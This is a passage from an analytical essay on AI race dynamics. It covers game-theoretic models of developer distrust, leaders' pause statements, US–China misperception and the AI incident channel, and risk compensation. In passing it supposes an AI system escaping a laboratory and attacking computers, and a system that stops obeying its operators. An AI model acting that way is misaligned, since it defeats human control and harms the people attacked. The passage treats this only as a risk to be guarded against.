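If each developer's suspicion is above 74%, both race. The chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 15%, even though both judge the technology correctly and neither is an unconditional racer.

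Suspicion matters only to a developer between the two thresholds. How much suspicion it can tolerate depends heavily on its perceived risk, p, and the limit is (4p − 0.3) / (2.7p).

| Perceived risk | Probability of an unconditional racer above which it races |
|---|---|
| 8% | 9% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 15% | 74% |
| 20% | 93% |

A mildly worried developer abandons restraint once it seriously doubts that its rival is holding back, while a developer that puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% holds back unless it is almost sure that its rival will race.

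A developer must also consider whether a worried rival would be too suspicious to pace. Suppose developer A, which puts the risk of catastrophe at 15%, thinks there is a 50% chance that B is an unconditional racer. That is well below the level at which A would race. But if A also thinks that a worried B would have a 50% chance of racing out of distrust, the total chance that B races is 75%, so A races. B may reason the same way about A.

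Racing doesn't correct the mistake. Each developer sees the other race, but a worried, distrustful rival would race just as an unconditional racer would, so this should not change anyone's mind. A developer that assumes any worried rival would have paced will wrongly conclude that its suspicion was right.

### When a stop takes time to notice

Fudenberg and Koh study this kind of distrust in *Racing to Ruin*, where developers can respond to each other over time. Two developers improve their AI at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a developer that stops cannot restart. A developer's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. The risk of disaster depends on how advanced the leading AI is and lasts only while a developer is still improving it. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits, but if both stop before one happens, they keep earning from what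 they have built.

Suppose first that each developer immediately sees when the other stops and knows that the other is rational. Once its rival has stopped, a developer compares the percentage by which continuing raises its future profits per unit of time with the probability, over the same time, of a disaster that would destroy them all. In the cases that matter here, the second rate eventually exceeds the first, and from then on the developer would rather stop.

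Beyond that point, either developer can end the race by stopping, because the other will see it and stop too. Neither therefore has a reason to continue, so the race ends by that point in every equilibrium. A developer that kept wrongly assuming its rival was about to quit would also stop there. Competition can still push the technology further than a monopolist would, but it does not lead to certain ruin.

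Fudenberg and Koh then assume that news of a stop reaches the rival after a random delay instead of instantly. A developer that stops first therefore falls behind for a while and is still exposed to the danger its rival creates. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes, even though each knows that the other is rational. In their main numerical example, such an equilibrium exists when the delay averages more than 15 units of time, though the length of a unit is arbitrary.

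### The rival that never stops

Finally, they add the possibility that the rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. Here, the developer's trust means the probability that the rival is rational.

Their example begins when the danger is already high enough that each developer would stop if the other did. Disaster arrives at a rate of 1 per unit of time, so a race lasts one unit on average. A developer's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 (alpha), and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25 (beta). Each developer discounts future profits at a rate of 0.1. Suppose news of a stop arrives at a rate of 0.5, so it takes two units on average.

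The formulas give the payoffs below, as multiples of a developer's current profit per unit of time. If both developers stop, for example, profits stay constant and safe, so each developer's payoff is 1 / 0.1 = 10. If both race forever, profits grow at a rate of 0.25 but disaster is likely to end them soon, so each payoff is 1 / (0.1 + 1 − 0.25) = 1.18.

| What the developer does | Rational rival | Rival that never stops |
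|---|---|---|
| Stops at once, when a rational rival would also stop at once | 10.00 | 0.74 |
| Keeps racing until it sees that the rival has stopped | 5.45 | 1.18 |
| Stops first, and a rational rival follows when it notices | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| Races for ever beside a rival that does the same | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Suppose that rational developers are expected to stop at once. A developer could stop as expected, or it could keep racing until it had proof that its rival had stopped. Waiting for proof protects it against a rival that never stops, which is worth 1.18 − 0.74, or 0.44. But if the rival is rational, waiting costs 10 − 5.45, or 4.55, because disaster may strike before the news arrives. Stopping is better only if trust is at least

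0.4357 / (0.4357 + 4.5455) = 8.7%.

Now suppose that a rational rival would also wait for proof. Somebody then has to stop first. That gains 3.24 − 1.18, or 2.07, if the rival is rational and follows, and loses 0.44 if it never stops. Stopping first is better only if trust is above

0.4357 / (0.4357 + 2.0668) = 17.4%.

If trust is below 8.7%, every equilibrium ends in disaster because no rational developer ever stops. Between 8.7% and 17.4%, two rational developers may both stop at once or both race forever, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 17.4%, an endless race between two rational developers becomes unlikely. If trust is 50%, the probability of such a race is at most 4.4% in any equilibrium.

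These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth about eight and a half times as much as racing forever. In the two-developer game, where restraint brings a smaller gain, a developer at 15% needs at least 26% trust. The values in *Racing to Ruin* illustrate how the model works and are not estimates for AI.

Distrust in that model is also accurate on average. If trust is 8%, then 92% of developers really never stop, and only about one pair in 150 consists of two rational developers. If developers trusted each other at 8% although far more of them were rational, they would be misjudging their rivals but would behave the same way, because their choices depend on what they believe. Two rational developers would race until disaster struck, each getting 1.18 when it could have had 10.

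### How faster news can end cooperation and then restore it

In *Racing to Ruin*, faster news of a rival's stop has two opposite effects. It makes stopping first less dangerous, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also means a developer loses less by racing on while it waits for proof, and if every rational developer waits, none of them stops first to provide that proof.

The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to a pair of developers whose trust is 8.3%.

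| Average delay before a stop becomes visible | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Result at 8.3% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 units | 7.3% | 25.9% | Stopping and ruin both possible |
| 1 unit | 12.2% | 11.1% | Ruin certain |
| 0.33 units | 23.9% | 6.8% | Stopping first pays |

With a delay of 3.3 units, a developer that waits for proof has a 77% chance of disaster before the news arrives, even if its rival has already stopped. That risk is high enough to make it stop when it is supposed to. With a delay of one unit, the chance is 50%, so waiting becomes tempting and the agreement to stop together breaks down, but stopping first is still too risky. With a delay of a third of a unit, the chance is only 25%, and a developer can risk stopping first in the hope that its rival will follow.

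At this level of trust, cooperation fails when the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units. Below about 0.56 it becomes viable again, with one developer leading and the other following, but it is not assured. In the model, the chance that two rational developers race for ever can still be as high as 66% at a delay of a third of a unit. If trust is below about 4.7%, even instant news would not prevent ruin.

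The paradox is a weak argument for secrecy, because it concerns news that a rival has stopped and depends on developers being unable to start again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let developers pause and resume as often as they like, and assume that each knows the other is rational. In their model, pacing is harder to sustain if developers can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a developer that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Even without distrust, racing and pacing can both be equilibria at intermediate levels of danger, so each developer's expectations of the other still matter.

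A developer that can resume also loses less by testing a rival. In the two-developer game, suppose that a developer at 15% paces alone for the first tenth of the race and then copies whatever its rival does, and that its payoff is an average over the two parts of the race. If the rival never paces, the trial lowers the developer's payoff by about 0.01. If the rival notices and paces for the remaining nine tenths, the developer gets 0.42 instead of −0.175. The trial is worthwhile if there is at least a 2% chance that the rival will respond, although a rival that can't see the pause won't respond.

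### Is the rival that never stops an extreme optimist?

The crazy type can be interpreted as an extreme optimist, but only under certain conditions, and Fudenberg and Koh do not make this claim themselves.

In their example, progress raises a developer's profits at a rate of 0.5. Suppose a rational developer wrongly believes that the probability of disaster per unit of time is 0.45, when it is really 1. It expects to get 20 from continuing after its rival stops, and 10 from stopping too. If its rival races for ever, it expects 3.33 from racing and 1.25 from stopping. It therefore races either way. Neither rate changes over time, so it never has a reason to stop, and its rival could not distinguish it from a crazy type.

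The same is true of any developer that puts the probability of disaster below alpha. Here that only means believing that the danger is less than half its actual size. The two sides in the 2023 forecasting project disagreed by far more than a factor of two.

But if the danger grows as the technology advances, an optimist eventually stops. If it grows by a factor of e^0.4 (about 1.5) per unit of time, and an optimist always thinks it is half its actual size, the optimist stops about 1.7 units too late. A worried rival would race alongside it until then, since stopping alone would not end the danger. An optimist may also learn from new evidence, which a crazy type would ignore.

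A developer with an accurate view of the danger would also never stop if progress raised its profits fast enough, which in this example means at a rate above 1. Its rival could see that it was not stopping, but could not tell whether the cause was optimism or the size of the reward.

### What public statements prove

If distrust can cause a race, developers might prevent one by telling each other that they are worried. Hassabis and Amodei seemed to tell each other this in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Fudenberg and Koh present the two men's remarks as a single exchange about a mutual pause, but the record doesn't fit that description neatly.

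Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports that in one session Hassabis backed a pause, provided every company and country joined. In a separate session with Amodei, Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good but would need coordination, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Amodei, who expected human-level AI sooner, replied "I prefer your timelines". When the moderator told Amodei he could just slow down, he said he couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce.

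Fudenberg and Koh, like Transformer, also attribute to Amodei the quote "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." The transcript attributes it to Hassabis, replying to the moderator's suggestion that everyone should hope for AI to take longer. The transcript was produced by speech-recognition software and carries a warning that it may contain errors, so the speaker remains uncertain. Whoever it was, he was talking about slower progress, not a mutual pause. On this evidence, Hassabis supported a pause if everyone joined, and Amodei wanted a slower pace but saw no way to enforce one.

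The exchange suggests that the two men trusted each other more than some of their other rivals. Amodei said that if America stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out". He expected China not to stop, and whether the United States and China judge each other correctly is a separate question.

Even a clear statement in favour of a mutual pause would be weak evidence of how worried a developer is. In the game, a developer that sees any risk at all would rather both developers pace than both race. If pacing delays the benefits of AI and so cuts the prize from 1 to 0.7, a sincere preference for a mutual pause shows only that the developer puts the risk above 3.3%.

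The statement may not be sincere, either. An optimist who puts the risk at 2% gains 0.31 by persuading a rival to pace when both would otherwise race, so it has reason to sound worried. Hassabis's condition is also hard to meet. If ten others had to join a pause, and each was independently 90% likely to do so, all ten would join only 35% of the time, so someone could sincerely promise to take part and never have to.

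Still, a statement is useful if worried developers are more likely to make it than unworried ones. Suppose A is 80% sure that B is an unconditional racer, and thinks a worried developer would be 1.5 times as likely as an unconditional racer to call for a slowdown. If B calls for one, A becomes 73% sure that B is a racer, just below the 74% threshold at which A can pace. If A had started at 95%, it would still be about 93% sure and would race.

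Public statements also have an advantage over private ones. If B privately tells A that it is worried, B may not know whether A believed it, and may race because it fears that A will. If both say publicly that they are worried, each knows that the other has heard it.

Such statements became more common later in 2026. According to Fortune (2026), staff from rival companies signed a statement in July calling on Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. The statement did not yet ask any company to slow down, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours.

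International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* observes that the developers' product launches in the first week of October "did not look like a pause". But these launches are weak evidence of insincerity. One was a smaller, cheaper Anthropic model and another was a new ChatGPT interface, and neither necessarily made the most advanced AI more capable.

The measures a developer asks for can be more informative than the worry it expresses. A developer that planned to cheat would rather have rivals pause because they trusted its word than accept inspectors who could catch it. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that at the end of November Amodei called for independent audits, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government power to block training runs. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already promised in September to accept independent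 evaluators with employee-like access.

There are other explanations for these requests. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because large laboratories can afford compliance costs that small ones can't. Others called the September agreement a cartel. Either motive could lead a company to support common rules without worrying about catastrophe. Up to a point, the motive doesn't matter to a rival that wants others to match its restraint, since a cartel member may do so too. But a company interested only in profit would presumably defect when racing became profitable enough, while a worried one might not.

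### What it would cost to be convincing

A developer can also show concern by giving something up. In the game, an optimist who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% loses about 0.274 over the whole race by pacing alone while the rival races, compared with 0.105 for a developer who puts it at 15%. Because the worried developer loses less by delaying, a delay is a better signal of concern than words.

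A short delay is still worth faking. Suppose that a developer paces alone for part of the race, and that its rival, now convinced, paces for the rest. An optimist would lose 0.274 multiplied by the length of the delay, as a fraction of the race, and then gain 0.31 multiplied by the remaining fraction by racing against a rival that paces. Pretending would be profitable unless the delay lasted at least

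0.31 / (0.31 + 0.274) = 53%

of the race. A shorter delay can convince a rival only if the rival would notice any later cheating and could resume racing.

Anthropic's delay is a real example. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company postponed pre-training its next flagship model from November to January. Pre-training is the costly first stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset. Amodei said that the company wanted stronger safeguards before training the next generation, and that no safety incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and the company was moving more than 100 other employees.

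The delay visibly sets the company back, so it is better evidence of concern than the remarks at Davos. But smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time. Six weeks is also probably far less than half of the race, so in the game an unworried developer could have accepted the same delay. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January. An extension would be stronger evidence, since each further week would be a greater sacrifice for an unworried developer than for a worried one.

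### Trusting a rival too much

A developer can also overestimate its rival's caution. Suppose a developer that perceives a 15% risk expects its rival to match its restraint, but the rival perceives a 2% risk and races. The developer then paces alone, which leaves it worse off by 0.105.

Unjustified distrust causes a much larger loss than misplaced trust. If two developers at 15% race because each wrongly thinks the other will, each gets −0.175 instead of 0.50, a loss of 0.675. Distrust also raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 15%, while misplaced trust lowers it from 15% to 12%.

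The gap is wider in Fudenberg and Koh's example. A developer that stops while its rival never does loses 0.44, whereas two rational developers that fail to stop together lose 8.82 each. But misplaced trust does not reduce the danger in this example, because the rival continues until a disaster occurs.

These comparisons leave out some of the harm from misplaced trust because they treat losing to a rival as merely failing to win. If a developer thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as its own would be good, its lower threshold rises to 15%. A developer that perceives a risk of exactly 15% then gains nothing by pacing even when its rival paces, so the slightest suspicion that the rival will race is enough to make it race too.

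A developer that paces because it wrongly expects its rival to do the same may also become less willing to pace afterwards. For example, a developer that puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% will pace if an equally capable rival paces and race if that rival races. Suppose it paces but the rival races ahead, leaving it with a one in ten chance of winning if both then make the same choice. A developer that far behind races whenever it perceives a risk below 13.5%, so it would now race even if the rival sincerely offered to pace.

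## Do the United States and China misread each other's concern about AI catastrophe?

At Davos, Amodei was confident that he and Hassabis could work out the competition between them, but he expected China to keep racing. Many American arguments for racing depend on the same expectation. If it is wrong, the two countries may be in a race that neither wants. Otherwise, understanding each other better would not end the race.

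### How a state can misread its rival

A state can see what its rival does but has to guess why. If the United States restricts sales of advanced chips because it fears Chinese cyberattacks, Chinese officials may think the purpose is to keep China weak, and respond by speeding up work on their own chips. American officials then see a rival hurrying to catch up, which seems to confirm their fears. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe.

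Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count planes and missiles but not AI, and that assessments of AI capabilities are often wrong. The United States and China may therefore disagree about who is ahead. Each will find it even harder to judge how worried the other is about misalignment, because that worry may have no visible signs.

In the two-developer game, misjudging a rival changes a state's choice only if its own perceived risk lies between the two thresholds, which depend on its position in the race. The thresholds are 1.5% and 5.7% for a leader that would win nine times in ten if both made the same choice, and 13.5% and 35.1% for the laggard. If the United States has a long lead, a Chinese misjudgement of American intentions could therefore matter over a much wider range of perceived risk than an American misjudgement of Chinese intentions.

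### What officials and experts say about the danger

Neither government seems to have published an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, so outsiders can only infer what officials believe from what they say and do.

When Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Losing human control could mean either that nobody can shut down a misaligned AI or that people have let an obedient AI make decisions they should make themselves. Only the first would be a catastrophe in the sense used here.

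Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an essay published in Spanish in October, that the Cyberspace Administration of China recently required safety tests, traceable models and safeguards against loss of control. These rules are better evidence of concern than a speech, because companies have to spend money to comply. But several government bodies share responsibility for AI, and requiring safeguards against losing control of today's systems does not show how dangerous officials think a superintelligence would be.

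In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and warned in a joint statement that humanity "again needs to coordinate to avert a catastrophe" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). They proposed limits on AI, including that no AI should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. Scientists who attend such meetings are probably more worried than their colleagues, and they do not decide what China's government or companies do. Amadori and colleagues also cite a report that the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has made artificial general intelligence the company's primary objective.

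American officials say more about winning. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 26 September, the day after Xi's state visit to Washington ended, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

Trump's later remarks were less consistent. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful". The same week, he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report that Mint cites in *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A Chinese official could use these remarks to support almost any view of how worried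 Trump is.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, leads the talks with China on AI. In June he told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead, ranking it above safety problems and unemployment (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

Someone can consider losing the AI race a bigger risk than catastrophe and still take catastrophe seriously. Suppose a state thinks it has an even chance of losing, and that a catastrophe would be four times as bad as a loss. The expected harm from losing then equals the expected harm from a 12.5% chance of catastrophe. An official with these beliefs could put the chance of catastrophe at 12% and still call defeat the bigger risk.

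Other influential Americans are openly alarmed. VOA reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November saying he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. Trump's administration decides American policy for now, but a rival that watched only the president would underestimate how concerned Americans are.

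Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers in general underestimate the danger. They argue, citing the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, that officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by asking officials.

### What each side thinks the other believes

The clearest American reading of China also comes from Bessent. In May he said he did not think there would be any discussions if China were leading the race, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He repeated the point in June, adding that the United States therefore had to keep its lead. On this account, China wants to talk about safety because it is behind, whether or not its officials worry about catastrophe.

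The game partly supports him, because an unworried laggard has much more reason to call for restraint than an unworried leader does. For example, a laggard might put the risk at only 2% and have a one-in-ten chance of winning if both states make the same choice. It would expect a payoff of 0.02 if both raced, and 0.28 if it persuaded the leader to pace and then raced anyway, a gain of 0.26. An equally unworried leader would gain only 0.07 from the same trick.

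But a worried laggard has even more reason to call for mutual pacing. If it puts the risk at 15%, it expects a payoff of −0.52 when both race and 0.10 when both pace, a gain of 0.62. We would expect China to be willing to talk whether or not it is worried, so Bessent can infer little about its concern from that willingness.

There is less direct evidence of how Chinese officials read the Americans. The news site Guancha (观察者网) reported Bessent's June speech in *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), whose headline accuses him of spouting nonsense. According to the article, the Trump administration puts competition with China at the centre of its AI strategy, despite Americans' growing worries about data centres and lost jobs. This portrays a government set on winning, but Chinese officials may privately see it differently.

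Officials in Beijing may distinguish between Trump and the people around him. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they blame divisions within his administration for the latest limits on chip sales, which gives them a reason to stay close to the president. If so, they may discount both the harshest and the most conciliatory statements by American officials.

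The US and Chinese governments have given different accounts of the same conversation, even about what to call AI. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. After his September talks with Xi, he wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Each government would find it much harder to check the other's view of the risk of losing control of AI than its view of a name.

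No published survey or interview study seems to have asked officials or researchers in one country how worried they think their counterparts in the other are. Claims that the two governments misread each other therefore rely on scattered remarks such as these, most of which politicians made for an audience at home. A useful study would ask people on both sides to estimate the risk and to guess the other side's answers.

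### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to talk regularly about AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. They promise a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American announcement uses "super intelligence", which is Trump's name for AI in general, so it does not limit the talks to AI that surpasses people.

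According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the talks grew out of trade negotiations, and the trade negotiators, Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, lead them. This gives the talks senior leaders, but AI safety has to compete with tariffs and mineral exports for their attention.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | After Trump's visit to China, the two governments agree to hold talks on AI |
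| 20–23 September | He and Bessent meet in the United States and hold the first session |
| 25–26 September | Both governments announce the dialogue and the incident channel |
| 10 November | Bessent describes what he expects the talks to cover |
| 16 November | The United States limits Chinese use of advanced chips in overseas data centres |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and promise more cooperation on AI |
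| 20 November | Bessent reports an understanding about military AI |

Bessent has described a wider agenda for future talks than the September announcements do. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, the talks could cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and how to keep cyber and biological weapons from groups such as terrorists. The first topic is close to catastrophe as defined here, so its inclusion is some evidence that the Treasury takes it seriously.

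In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said one aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

The incident channel could correct some misunderstandings. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American computers, Beijing could explain that it had not ordered the attack. But a government can report only the incidents it knows about, and Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The voluntary accord that leading American companies signed in September does not require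 it either. The main federal body that tests AI has an annual budget of about $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies, but it has no central body that specialises in AI safety.

Silence on the channel would therefore be hard to interpret. Beijing would not know whether Washington had nothing to report, was hiding something or had never heard about an incident inside an American company. A government that expected prompt warnings and later discovered an unreported incident might trust its rival less than if the channel had never existed.

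The Shenzhen summit did not clarify how the dialogue would work, and it is unclear whether the separate session due in November took place. The summit's most concrete result concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

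VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Even a strict version would only stop generals from handing a decision to an AI system, and would not control a system that had stopped obeying them.

The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit of leading economies in Miami.

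### Is the race itself a misperception?

If one country leads in building advanced AI, the other may fear permanent domination. This fear rests on what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, the belief that whoever first builds a sufficiently advanced AI will be able to control it and use it to overpower everyone else. People who hold the extinction doctrine expect equally powerful AI but think nobody will be able to control it. Those who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of people's work without changing the balance of power so drastically.

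Two states with different doctrines could easily misread each other. Suppose Chinese officials hold the replacement doctrine and want AI mainly for its economic benefits, while American officials hold the dominance doctrine. The Americans could then mistake ordinary investment in Chinese factories, hospitals and data centres for an attempt to dominate the world, and speed up their own AI development in response.

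Rendall and colleagues think this kind of misreading is a real danger. They write that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States but that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so they advise the United States to avoid provoking a race. But Alibaba's stated objective suggests that at least one large Chinese company wants more than useful tools, and the Chinese government's silence about superintelligence does not prove that it has no plans to build it.

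Ó hÉigeartaigh examines this question in the book chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he lists assumptions behind the strong version of the race scenario, including that AI can speed up AI research and that a leader could eventually hold or extend its advantage indefinitely. He accepts that AI may one day become capable enough for this. But if the assumptions are false, two states could race for a permanent advantage that neither can win.

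Misjudging the prize in this way can matter as much as misjudging the rival. Suppose two equal states each put the risk of catastrophe at 15%, and so copy each other. If they discovered that the prize was worth only half as much as they had thought, a catastrophe would be eight times as bad as winning is good, instead of four times. The upper threshold would fall from 23.1% to 14.3%, below their 15% estimate, so both would pace, whatever they expected the other to do.

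Khlaaf and Myers West are more dismissive of the arms race, which they call "purported". They argue that comparisons with nuclear weapons are largely unfounded, because AI is a tool for automating work and supporting decisions, not itself a weapon. They also think that lowering safety standards to stay ahead could weaken the United States. But they regard existential risk from AI as speculative too, so their argument supports the view that governments exaggerate the race and not the view that they underestimate catastrophe.

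### The case that each side simply wants to win

The contrary view is that the two governments understand each other well. American officials openly say they intend to stay ahead, and China is building its own supply of chips. Both are gathering allies. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, describes Pax Silica, an American initiative with 26 signatories that aims to secure supplies for AI and reduce dependence on China. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July, has grown to 37 members. The editorial concludes that the Shenzhen summit gave the rivals a channel for managing serious dangers, but that the race has entered a "sharper, more relentless phase".

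Rivals that know each other's beliefs can still end up in a race. The table shows how the thresholds for two equal states change with how bad it is to lose to the other. As before, winning is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −4.

| Cost of losing to the rival | Races whatever its rival does if it perceives a risk below | Paces whatever its rival does if it perceives a risk above |
|---|---|---|
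| 0 | 7.5% | 23.1% |
| 0.5 | 11.3% | 31.0% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 47.4% |

Suppose that each state puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, knows that the other does too, and assigns losing a payoff of −0.5. Both race, and each expects a payoff of −0.175, whereas each would expect 0.25 if both paced. Neither has misread the other, but each would race even if it were certain that the other would pace, so learning more about its rival's worries would not change its choice. To avoid the race, the two states would need a way to enforce an agreement or a reason to fear defeat less.

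Reassurance would work only on states that race out of distrust, such as two that put the risk of catastrophe at 15% and see no harm in losing the race. An outsider who saw only that two states were racing could not tell whether distrust was the reason.

The events of autumn 2026 do not settle the question. The United States tightened its limits on chips less than two months after agreeing to the dialogue, as we would expect if Washington mainly wanted to win. But the dialogue had barely begun, and the new rules followed a spying scandal involving the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. A worried government might also restrict its rival's chips while slowing its own AI development, because a longer lead would make slowing down easier.

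The United States seems more likely to misread China than China is to misread the United States. American officials have said so often that they want to win the AI race that Chinese officials could hardly miss it. China's position is harder to read because its government sets rules to prevent loss of control of AI while its companies pursue artificial general intelligence. Bessent confidently says China is interested in talks because it is behind, but he could just as easily say that if China were frightened of an AI catastrophe.

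## Does a safer technology make developers race faster?

In the examples so far, the danger of racing has stayed the same while developers misjudged it or misread each other. Safety research can make AI less dangerous, but a developer that feels safer may go faster. Economists call this risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become, or seems, safer. The offset is partial if the extra risk cancels only some of the safety gain, but if the extra risk is larger than the gain, there is a full reversal and a disaster becomes more likely than before.

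### What happened when cars became safer

In 1968 federal rules made safety devices such as seat belts compulsory in American cars. Peltzman (1975) concluded in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* that drivers had since begun to take somewhat more risks. According to Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, a history of his ideas by a colleague, Peltzman also found in a 1975 paper that crashes had become more frequent but less harmful to drivers, and that deaths among pedestrians and cyclists had risen enough to leave the total number of deaths unchanged.

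The claim that drivers cancelled out the whole benefit has not stood up well. Critics objected to how Peltzman used his data, and Chicago Booth reports that he accepted some of the criticism. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to other research showing that belts and safer designs had substantially reduced deaths. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset, but the direct benefit of the devices appeared to be much larger.

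Later work on seat belt laws is also fairly reassuring. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belts reduced traffic deaths, though by much less than the government's road safety agency assumed, with no significant sign of riskier driving. A 2023 replication, listed in FORRT's entry on the paper, found that the stricter kind of seat belt law was associated with a 5–9% fall in deaths among people in vehicles.

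It remains plausible that riskier driving partly offsets the benefits of safer cars, but the effect is hard to measure. According to *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, most tests have found an offset, though they used aggregate data, which do not show how individual drivers behave. Data on individual drivers have problems too, because police reports cover only trips that ended in a crash and people who wear seat belts tend to be more careful anyway, as Maheshri and Winston (2026) explain in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*. They cite their own earlier study, in which riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes.

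Risk compensation may be strongest where speed wins prizes. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites two studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, where the evidence for a large effect is especially strong. A commuter who drives recklessly saves a few minutes, but a racing driver who goes slightly faster may win, and AI developers are closer to the racing driver.

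### How much of a safety gain a race gives back

Gan's model of three equal developers shows how a partial offset might work in an AI race. Each developer divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. At full speed the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. The race runs from AI that can automate the engineering work of AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It lasts 18 months, but the second half of the progress takes only about three months because more capable AI speeds up the research.

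Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later AI less dangerous. A year of research at the 5% share cuts the danger at any later level of capability to about 36% of what it would otherwise be.

The danger is a monthly hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has occurred yet. Part of it comes from using a capable AI and grows with every month of exposure. The rest comes from training a more capable AI whose properties nobody knows yet. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to about an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year.

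A developer that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer exposed to the danger. It accepts another month of delay only if the reduction in danger makes up for arriving later and being less likely to win the prize. When safety research becomes more productive, less danger remains, so another month of delay reduces it by less. Because the prize is as attractive as before, developers speed up.

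The table gives Gan's results when safety research becomes more productive than in the baseline.

| Productivity of safety research | Research share developers choose | Catastrophe if their speed did not change | Catastrophe at the speed they choose | Share of the safety gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 75% | 75% | None |
| 1.25 times | 61% | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 78% | 51% | 59% | 34% |
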